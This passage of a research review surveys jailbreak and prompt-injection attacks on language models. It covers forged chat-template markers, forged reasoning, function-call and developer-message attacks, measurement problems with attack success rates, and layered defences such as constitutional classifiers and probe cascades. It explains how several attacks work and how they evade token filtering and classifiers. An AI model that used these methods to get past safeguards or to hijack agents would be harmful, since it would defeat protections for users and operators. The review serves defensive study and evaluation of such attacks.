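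MetaBreak arranges its forged markers so that the extra marker seems to fit a pattern. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 440 requests on seven online services, alongside Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts.

| Target | Request alone | MetaBreak | Persuasive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13.6% | 94.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2% | 71.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.4% | 50.7% | 63.0% |
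| Gemma 2 27B | 14.3% | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| Phi-4 | 21.4% | 39.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 55.5% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.6% | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| Average | 22.3% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

The rates for direct requests are high because some of the requests are mild, such as drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey. The last two models' special tokens are secret, so Zhu and colleagues attacked them differently, by sending messages labelled as the assistant's through the API. The results for those two models therefore add to the evidence about forged histories.

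On the open-weight models, the markers themselves mattered. Zhu and colleagues ran the four models on their own server and replaced each special token in the attack with a random ordinary one. Average success fell from 62% to 29%, about the same as for a direct request.

### When the attacker is a third party

In a jailbreak, the user forges the role markers. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) applies the same method to attacks by an outsider who can only change what an AI agent reads through its tools. The recipe site that hides a line about flour in its pages could add markers that appear to end the tool result and open a message from the user, so that the hidden recommendation looks like part of the user's request.

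At this point a jailbreak technique has become a prompt injection. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because the action, such as making a payment, may be harmless in itself and wrong only because of who asked for it. The outside attacker also has a harder task than a jailbreaker. Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the user's request or the agent's instructions, and must succeed with a single piece of text.

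The tests covered six open-weight models on two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Some injections were a plain command, while others contained an invented seven-turn dialogue in which a user and an assistant gradually agree on the action. The table gives average success rates over the six models.

| Injection | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command as plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
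| Command with forged markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Invented dialogue as plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Invented dialogue with forged markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The last two rows use the same dialogue, so the markers account for the difference between them. On InjecAgent, the dialogue did worse than a bare command until it had markers.

The effect varied widely between models. With a forged command, the attack success rate on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 resisted because its template separates roles only lightly, so a forged marker carries less authority. If so, the clear markers that help a model follow a conversation also make forgeries more effective, but the evidence comes from only a few models.

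An attacker who doesn't know a closed model's markers can borrow those of an open model from the same company. Using gpt-oss's markers raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%. On the same benchmark, borrowed markers never raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro above about 10%.

### Removing the special tokens

The obvious fix is to have the software delete special tokens from anything a user or tool supplies, or escape them by encoding them as ordinary characters. This works against an attacker who doesn't adapt. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the special tokens from their attack, average success on the four local models fell to 26%, slightly below the rate for a direct request. The fix also takes little effort, but two popular chat services they checked, Poe and HuggingChat, weren't using it.

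Deleting special tokens stops only exact matches. An ordinary token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, may be close to that of a special token, and the model then treats the two similarly. Zhu and colleagues found that close substitutes could restore most or all of the attack's success. On Phi-4, the attack's success rate fell by 34 percentage points when similarity dropped from 83% to 77% on their scale. An attacker needs access to the embeddings to find a substitute, so this weakness applies to open-weight models, including those that a company runs online.

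Escaping leaves text that still looks like a marker, and that text can still affect the model. Chang and colleagues attacked each open model with the other models' markers, most of which the target would presumably read as ordinary text. On InjecAgent, Llama 4's markers raised the success rate against Kimi K2 from 16% to 40%. But other models' markers often did no better than plain text on that benchmark, and sometimes did worse, though they were more useful on AgentDojo. Attacks that used slightly altered versions of a model's own markers also worked better than plain text, so a filter that looks for exact strings isn't enough.

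### How a model decides who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that an attacker may not need role markers. By their account, a model infers the source of text partly from its style, so a passage written like a user's request can gain a user's authority even inside a correctly labelled tool result.

In their main test, Ye and colleagues forged the target model's reasoning. Reasoning models are trained to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning. The researchers had another model write text that imitated the target's reasoning style and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They placed this text after the request in the user's message. In our example, the reader would ask for the murderer's name, then add a passage in the style of the assistant's private notes concluding that the rules permit the answer.

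Six OpenAI models received 313 harmful requests in this form, each in a single message with no retries. The average success rate was about 60%, with rates above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and between 17% and 52% for the three sizes of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, though the figures for the latter come from OpenAI's own model documentation. The test included no other companies' models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 as its leading model.

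The attack's success depended far more on the style of the forged reasoning than on the quality of its argument. Ye and colleagues wrote versions with absurd reasons, equivalent to saying that the murderer's name is permitted because the reader has a green shirt. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. When they had a model reword the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%.

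The method also worked on agents. Each agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

### Measuring roles inside the model

These results show what the models did, but a model might recognise the true source of a text and follow it anyway. To look for the cause, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At each token t, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, h, and a linear probe turns it into a probability for each role r, typically as

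$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + c_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + c_{r'})}$$

where training sets the weights w and constants c.

Ye and colleagues trained a probe on neutral passages from the web, placing each passage under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could only learn the effect of the label on the model's activity. In ordinary conversations, a user's message usually reads like a question and the reasoning channel like someone working through a problem, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise the style instead of the label.

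They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With correct labels, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a user message. In 200 real conversations on each of four open models, user-written text still scored 76% to 88% as user text when it carried a tool label.

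The forged reasoning scored 79% on average, higher than the models' real reasoning at 68%. Rewording the forgeries reduced their score to 29%. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by this score and found that the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. This trend is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because it partly repeats the earlier finding that rewording lowers both the score and the success rate. Half of the attempts used the original forgeries and half used the reworded ones.

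A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers wrote 212 wrappers for one fixed command to an agent, and some of the wrappers simply stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, they used the probe to score how closely the command resembled user text, leaving the wrapper's own text out of the score. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Higher scores went with more success even among wrappers that made the same claim about the command's source.

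The probes may detect the model's belief about who is speaking, or they may detect its expectation that a reasoning label will be followed by text in a certain style. Ye and colleagues answer that labels, style and plain statements all shift the same measurement, which also predicts the model's behavior. They examined the internals of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but had no access to those of o4-mini or GPT-5.

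Their claim that style overrides labels is also too strong as a general rule. Kaya and colleagues found that changing only the label from user to assistant could get the same instructions past a hardened system prompt. Chang and colleagues' invented dialogue worked far better with markers than without them. Models evidently use both style and labels, and an attacker can forge whichever one a system doesn't protect.

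### Function calls and developer messages

Tools add more places for an attacker to put text. For a function call, a developer first gives the model the function's name, its purpose and the arguments it needs. The model then writes the arguments, a program runs the function, and the result comes back in a tool message.

A reading assistant that refuses to name a novel's murderer in conversation might still supply the name if a function for printing bookmarks requires it as an argument. In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack on six models with 50 AdvBench requests. They described a function whose argument would contain the forbidden answer, and used an API setting that forces the model to call it. With up to five tries per request, success rates ranged from 86% to 100% across the models, as judged by GPT-4.

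For three of the models, the researchers also sent the same text as an ordinary chat message and, in a separate test, made the function call optional.

| Model | Forced call | Optional call | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that developers had done less safety training on function calls than on chat. The tests with optional function calls support this for Claude and Gemini, which complied far more often in those tests than in chat. GPT-4o complied less often than in chat when it could decline the call, so forcing the call seems to explain nearly all of the attack's success on that model.

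Adding a warning to the end of the function's description cut the attack's success rate to 0% on these three models and 10% on an older GPT-4. But the attacker writes the description, so the provider would have to add the warning. Nobody had tried adapting the attack to get around the warning, either. A provider could also stop clients from forcing the model to call a function, but that would make it harder for honest developers to build reliable programs.

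All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones are still vulnerable. In *Beyond the Prompt* (July 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues spread a harmful request over the function definitions, arguments and tool feedback of an invented office task. They tested six commercial models from five providers and report that this attack had the highest average success rate of those they compared, using fewer than 1.5 queries per request on average. A filter that checks each part separately may miss the harmful request, so they argue for checking the parts together. Their attacker is a programmer with API access who obtains harmful text but doesn't cause any real tool to act. The attack doesn't apply where the application's own server fixes the function definitions.

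Developer messages raise a similar problem. OpenAI has moved much of the system prompt's job to the developer role. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that hostile developer messages written for OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini markedly strengthened existing attacks, including one based on forged reasoning. It is less clear whether this works on other companies' models, because the paper reports both that the attacks transfer well to the system prompts of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models and that using the system role has no significant effect.

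The effect was already visible in 2023, when Wei and colleagues' "evil confidant" prompt worked on GPT-4 only if they put it in the system prompt. An application needs its developer's instructions to outrank its users' messages. But anyone who buys an API key can write developer messages and function definitions, so the provider may not know who wrote them.

### Teaching a model to rank its sources

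In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which is an order of authority among messages. The model learns from examples in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one and the right answer follows the higher-ranked message.

Plain commands hidden in web pages now mostly fail, as they did in Ye and colleagues' agent test. Hierarchy training may be part of the reason, but models could also resist these commands because they have learned what common attacks look like. Ye and colleagues think the second explanation is the main one, and cite work in which people broke models that had near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. They didn't compare models with and without hierarchy training, so their experiments can't show how much the training helps.

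Because the system prompt comes first in most conversations, a model may also learn during training to give authority to whatever text comes first. Ye and colleagues cite a study that found such shortcuts in models trained to separate roles, and their own probes showed something similar. The later a token came in the sequence, the less it registered as system text, and inserting new system markers did not change this.

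Training a model on more examples of a known attack helps against that attack. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on their own format attacks and tested it on the same kinds of attack. The attacks' success rate fell from between 38% and 89% to at most 6.4%. The model's score on a test of conversation and instruction-following also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. Ye and colleagues expect a further drawback if a model learns to distrust anything that reads like reasoning, because it may then rely less on its own reasoning.

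### Marking every token with its role

Another repair is to build the role into the model's input. A chat template marks only where a message begins and ends, so the model has to keep track of the role over everything in between. The software could instead attach the role to each token. In a simple version, the input for token t is

$$z_t = E(x_t) + R(\rho_t)$$

where E is the token's usual list of numbers, ρ is its role, and R is a list of numbers for that role. A user chooses the words x, but the software sets ρ, so no typed text can change it.

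Ye and colleagues list several proposals of this general kind but don't test them, so their results show that such a mark is needed, but not that it works. Chang and colleagues tested a weaker version on Qwen3 and Grok-3, which only puts delimiters around tool results in the text. Even with that defence, forged markers succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence.

A developer would have to train the model to use the marks. Style and role nearly always agree in ordinary conversations, so the model could keep relying on style unless its training included text whose style and role conflict. The developer could then use role probes to check whether the marks had changed how the model represents such text.

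A provider also can't judge from a role marker whether to trust a client. If a programmer sends a hostile developer message or function definition through the API, the software will correctly mark it as the developer's.

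## Did attacks move from one level to the next, or did the list grow?

In the four-level account, attacks moved from words to meaning, then to the course of a conversation, and then to the message format. Testing this order requires the dates when attacks became public, which can differ from the dates in surveys. The table in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists DAN under 2024, the year of the paper it cites, but DAN was on Reddit in December 2022. The same table lists PAIR under 2023, while *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the conference version, dated 2025. The timeline below uses the earlier dates, though users may have tried some of these methods before anyone wrote them up.

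| First public | Attack | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Role-play and other hand-written prompts, on ChatGPT's release day | Semantic |
| 2023 | Requests in Base64, ciphers and rare languages | Semantic |
| 2023 | A persona prompt that worked on GPT-4 only as a system message | Semantic and protocol |
| July 2023 | GCG suffixes | Payload |
| 2023 | "Chain of utterances" prompts, which Hong and colleagues class as multi-turn | Temporal |
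| 2024 | Persuasion, ASCII art, the past tense | Semantic |
| April 2024 | Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking | Temporal |
| 2024 | Altered chat templates, injected special tokens, forced function calls | Protocol |
| 2024 | Best-of-N | Payload |
| March 2025 | A forged reply that ends with an offer | Protocol |
| 2025 | Harmful requests in verse | Semantic |

The first two levels are in the wrong order, since people were writing role-play prompts about eight months before GCG. Duan and Qian could defend their order, since they describe the earliest attacks as "adversarial noise or clever phrasing", which puts hand-written prompts in the first stage. But this groups DAN with GCG, even though a filter for gibberish would stop only GCG.

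Temporal and protocol attacks mostly came later, but only by about a year, and new semantic attacks kept appearing after them. For example, researchers published attacks on chat templates in 2024, before anyone had tested jailbreaks written in verse on a large scale.

Work on the payload level didn't stop either. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues list, 11 build the prompt at least partly token by token: two of the nine from 2023, seven of the 17 from 2024 and two of the eight from 2025. The list is a selection, but nothing in it suggests that researchers abandoned these attacks once they had found others.

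### Why published success rates can't settle it

Attackers may also have moved from one level to the next because success was higher there. Published success rates are poor evidence of this because researchers obtained them in different ways. Here is one prominent result from each level.

| Attack | Requests | Target | Budget | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | 100 from AdvBench | Vicuna-7B, with access to its weights | 256,000 evaluations per suffix | A reasonable attempt at the request | 99% |
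| Hand-written poems (2025) | 20 written for the study | 25 models | One try | Majority vote of three models | 62% |
| Crescendo (2024) | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | Ten runs of up to ten rounds | GPT-4's verdict, with a second check | 98% |
| Forged history with a delayed answer (2025) | 520 from AdvBench | Llama 3 8B | One try | Llama Guard 2's verdict | 60% |

The last column can't be used to judge which level works best, because GCG's figure comes from a model that was easy to jailbreak, and Crescendo's counts a request as a success if any of the ten runs succeeded.

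Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, list six things that a study has to specify before anyone can interpret its success rate:

- which behaviours count as harmful
- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when they stop
- how the judge scores refusals and partial answers
- how often the system refuses harmless requests
- which model version, system prompt, settings and tools the test used

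If two studies differ on one of these, their rates may measure different quantities under the same name.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the problem to a medical trial that sets one treatment's three-year survival rate against another's two-year rate. Recruiting more patients wouldn't help. They treat a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which for a single try is

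$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R, P)\big]$$

Here P is a harmful request drawn from a distribution D, R is the model's response to the attack under stated conditions, and s is 1 if a perfect judge would call the response a success and 0 otherwise. A real study has only a sample of requests and an imperfect judge. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and both studies measured them accurately. Studies of attacks at different levels often fail the first condition because they use different requests, access and budgets.

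### Successes with nothing in them

The second condition fails when a judge counts useless answers as successes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed the beginning of an answer, which seemed to comply. Souly and colleagues read whole answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

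They then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 60 forbidden requests. The responses came from 17 jailbreaks and four models, one of which had no safety training, because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of automated judges, including their own, in which a language model fills in the formula

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

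"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks the publisher's reading assistant for the murderer's name, and it replies that the murderer was somebody with a dark secret. That reply might get 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, which gives a score of about 0.38. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would give it 1.

| Judge | Average error against people's ratings | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
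|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the judge and people ranked the jailbreaks in the same order. The search for refusal phrases has a negative value, so it tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people found less useful. A history of attacks based on such scores could reverse their order of effectiveness.

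According to Souly and colleagues, the gap exists because jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. In two experiments designed to isolate this effect, they found that rewriting a prompt in the style of a jailbreak significantly reduced a model's ability to answer it.

A judge that does well on one set of attacks can still fail on another. Hong and colleagues took saved answers to a single attack, which disguises the request as a piece of analysis, and had the HarmBench classifier mark them twice. When they gave the classifier the original request for comparison, it labelled between 3% and 18% of the answers harmful, depending on which model had helped write the attack. When they gave it the attack prompt instead, it labelled 83% to 94% harmful. Neither set of labels is obviously right, because the attack prompt may bias the classifier and the original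 request may not match what the model was answering.

### What retries do to a rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. So two studies of the same attack on the same model could correctly report success rates of 2% and 87% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

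Real attempts are rarely independent. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the curve of success rate against number of attempts differs between near-copies of a prompt, fresh random variations and prompts that adapt to earlier answers. Requests also differ in difficulty. If an attack works half the time on 4% of requests and never on the others, its single-try rate is again 2%, but after 100 attempts it will have succeeded on only 4% of requests. The 87% is therefore the most that an attack with a 2% average can reach after 100 attempts when repeated attempts at each request are independent.

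Best-of-N's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet are consistent with this. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries. If every request had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on virtually all of them within 10,000 tries, but it still failed on 22%.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 requests at different temperatures. The average single-try success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests spread over many more values. The single-try average is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker gains by trying again.

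Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one success for 63% of requests on which all 100 attempts failed.

### The same conditions for every attack

Xu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by running 13 attacks on ten models with the same benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows five of the attacks. LLM-Adaptive combines a written prompt with a suffix found by search, ReNeLLM rewords a request and hides it in a harmless-looking task, and ActorBreaker works over several turns.

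| Attack | Level | GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (2024) | Payload and semantic | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Best-of-N (2024) | Payload | 42.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| CipherChat (2023) | Semantic | 9.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| ReNeLLM (2023) | Semantic | 83% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 81% |
| ActorBreaker (2024) | Temporal | 70% | 53% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
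| Average of all 13 | | 59.2% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 61.8% |

The evidence for a real shift is in the middle columns. On o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attacks that search for odd text had almost stopped working, while the multi-turn attack still succeeded on between a third and a half of requests. Guard classifiers also give attackers good reason to move away from noise. When Xu and colleagues added Llama Guard to two small open models, Best-of-N's success fell by 98% on one and 100% on the other, while ActorBreaker's fell by only 21% and 52%.

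New product features also made new attacks possible. Many-shot jailbreaking needs a model that accepts long inputs, and some protocol attacks, such as hiding a request in a function's arguments, became possible only when models could call functions.

But the same table also contains evidence against this. ReNeLLM, a 2023 attack that needs no conversation, beat ActorBreaker on all four of these models. CipherChat, from the same year, worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on GPT-3.5, probably because a more capable model is better at reading ciphers. Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-3.5. Llama Guard cut the success of PAIR, which sends single messages, by 25% on one model and not at all on the other, so fluent wording got past it as well as extra turns did.

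It is also only partly true that defences first blocked the attacks that used the fewest tokens. Xu and colleagues measured the token use of 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B. LLM-Adaptive, which uses the kind of suffix search that newer models resist well, used the most, at about 444,000 tokens on average. ActorBreaker used about 82,000, and a fixed prompt that presents the request as code used under 900.

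Hong and colleagues tested newer models with 100 harmful requests and 20 attacks, 16 of which work on closed models. Against GPT-5.2, these 16 succeeded only 4.7% of the time on average, but the most successful, GPTFuzzer, reached 41.8%. GPTFuzzer is a 2023 method that repeatedly mutates known jailbreak prompts, the kind of prompt used in the first jailbreaks. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 11%, but CodeChameleon, which encodes the request and wraps it in code, reached 68%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

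Attack success rates are hard to interpret even when the attacks are tested under the same conditions. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 55% of the harmful requests when asked directly but only 25% on average under attack, often because it couldn't understand the disguised version. A low success rate for an encoding attack on a weak model may therefore have nothing to do with safety.

Rankings of whole categories were also fragile. On the open models, attacks that use a language model to search for wording led by 3.9 percentage points, but trailed by 2.0 points when Hong and colleagues left out GPTFuzzer. If one method can reverse the order of two categories, a claim that one level has overtaken another needs evidence from many methods at each level.

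Neither study covers all four levels. Xu and colleagues exclude prefills and have no category for role labels, and Hong and colleagues test only single-turn attacks. We therefore can't tell from their results whether protocol attacks succeed more often than the rest. Separating changes in the attacks from changes in the models would require repeating the same tests, with the same judge and settings, as new models appear, which Hong and colleagues recommend.

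On present evidence, the list of attacks grew, though some older attacks lost most of their effectiveness on some models. Ulurmak and Kurban describe jailbreaks along four overlapping axes: token-level optimisation, manipulation of meaning, multi-turn interaction, and the exploitation of tools. This description fits the evidence better than a sequence of stages does.

### Attacks in combination

Older techniques often survive as parts of newer attacks, so attackers did not simply move from one level to the next. Wei and colleagues' most successful attack on GPT-4 in 2023 was already a combination of techniques.

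In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, an April preprint from a security company, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) claim that techniques that fail alone can succeed together. They attacked gpt-oss-20b with three techniques: a table that contrasts a bad answer with a good one, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. In our example, a reader might pose as a professor of crime fiction and ask for a table comparing a review that spoils the ending with one that doesn't, with a confidence score for each.

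| Techniques used | Harm categories in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Contrasting table | 1 of 7 |
| Table and persona | 2 of 7 |
| Persona and confidence score | 3 of 7 |
| Table and confidence score | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

Shida and colleagues report this as a rise from 14.3% to 71.4%. Those percentages are one seventh and five sevenths, so they appear to be shares of seven categories, although the test used ten prompts in each. With so few categories, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two attacks were equally strong. They report results for only the table on its own, so they haven't shown that the other two techniques fail alone. Adding the persona to the table and the third technique gained nothing. They attribute the effect to an overload of the model's "cognitive resources" but report no measurement of it. Competing objectives would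 also explain the result, since each technique gives the model another legitimate-looking instruction to follow.

An attacker can also combine methods by trying them in turn. Hong and colleagues ran one attack on Qwen3-8B with four different models as the attacker's assistant. Each version succeeded on between 27% and 61% of the requests, but at least one version succeeded on 88% of them, because the assistants succeeded on different requests.

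Chang and colleagues tested the parts of their prompt injections separately, which gives clearer evidence that techniques from different levels add to each other. On AgentDojo, combining an invented dialogue with forged role markers worked better than using either alone.

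## How well do the safeguards of 2026 hold?

An attacker who can combine levels will look for any level a provider has left unguarded, so the large developers now surround a model with several safeguards. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others" in a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May 2026.

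The layers add less protection when they miss the same attacks. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones. A guard classifier built from a language model may well miss some of the attacks that fool that model.

A classifier that checks the model's answer has an advantage against attacks at every level, because the forbidden content has to appear in the answer whether the attacker used a poem, a long conversation or a forged history.

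### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented safeguard of this kind is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guard classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and what to block. In an example from Anthropic's 2025 post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.

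The developer uses the rules to generate training data. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software makes variants of these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. The classifiers also train on a pool of harmless requests to learn what they shouldn't block. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real examples.

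The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see an answer appear word by word. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. If t stands for the answer's tokens, and y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training reduces

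$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening tokens. The first term makes it keep predicting ordinary text too, which helps keep it from fitting the examples too narrowly. The software can't reverse a decision to stop, so p gradually becomes, during training, the highest estimate so far.

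The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are meant to prevent universal jailbreaks in that domain. Building such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is 0.6%.

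### What the bounties found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could win up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One appeared to, but the researchers found that, because of a software fault, the system had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged it.

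But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it wasn't usable as a product. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error for a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. It also required 23.7% more computation.

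In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people or teams passed all eight levels, but only in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The most successful entries relied largely on semantic disguises of kinds researchers had known since 2023.

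The demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against the kind of request in the bounty prompts. On a random tenth of these prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and safety training only lowered this to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to safety training, since the red-teamers wrote these prompts to get past it.

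### Reading the question with the answer

The first design checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss harmful exchanges whose parts look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for ways to use it less.

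Their first step to reduce computing was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, because the second stage decides whether to refuse. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but according to Cunningham and colleagues its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks.

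The second saving came from using a linear probe as the first stage. Like Ye and colleagues' role probes, it reads the guarded model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

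Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a difficulty. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, but the training label calls the whole exchange harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe to be suspicious of those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the loss at each token t the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

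where z̄ is the probe's harmfulness score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose an answer has only two positions, with scores of −4 and 3, and τ is 1. The first gets about 0.1% of the weight and the second 99.9%, so the probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any confident false alarm.

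In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the external classifier together did better on saved jailbreak attempts than either did alone. The probe's predictions correlated less with the classifier's than two external classifiers' predictions did with each other, so the probe and classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes, which makes layering them more useful.

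Anthropic tested each design in a bounty with eight questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
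| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

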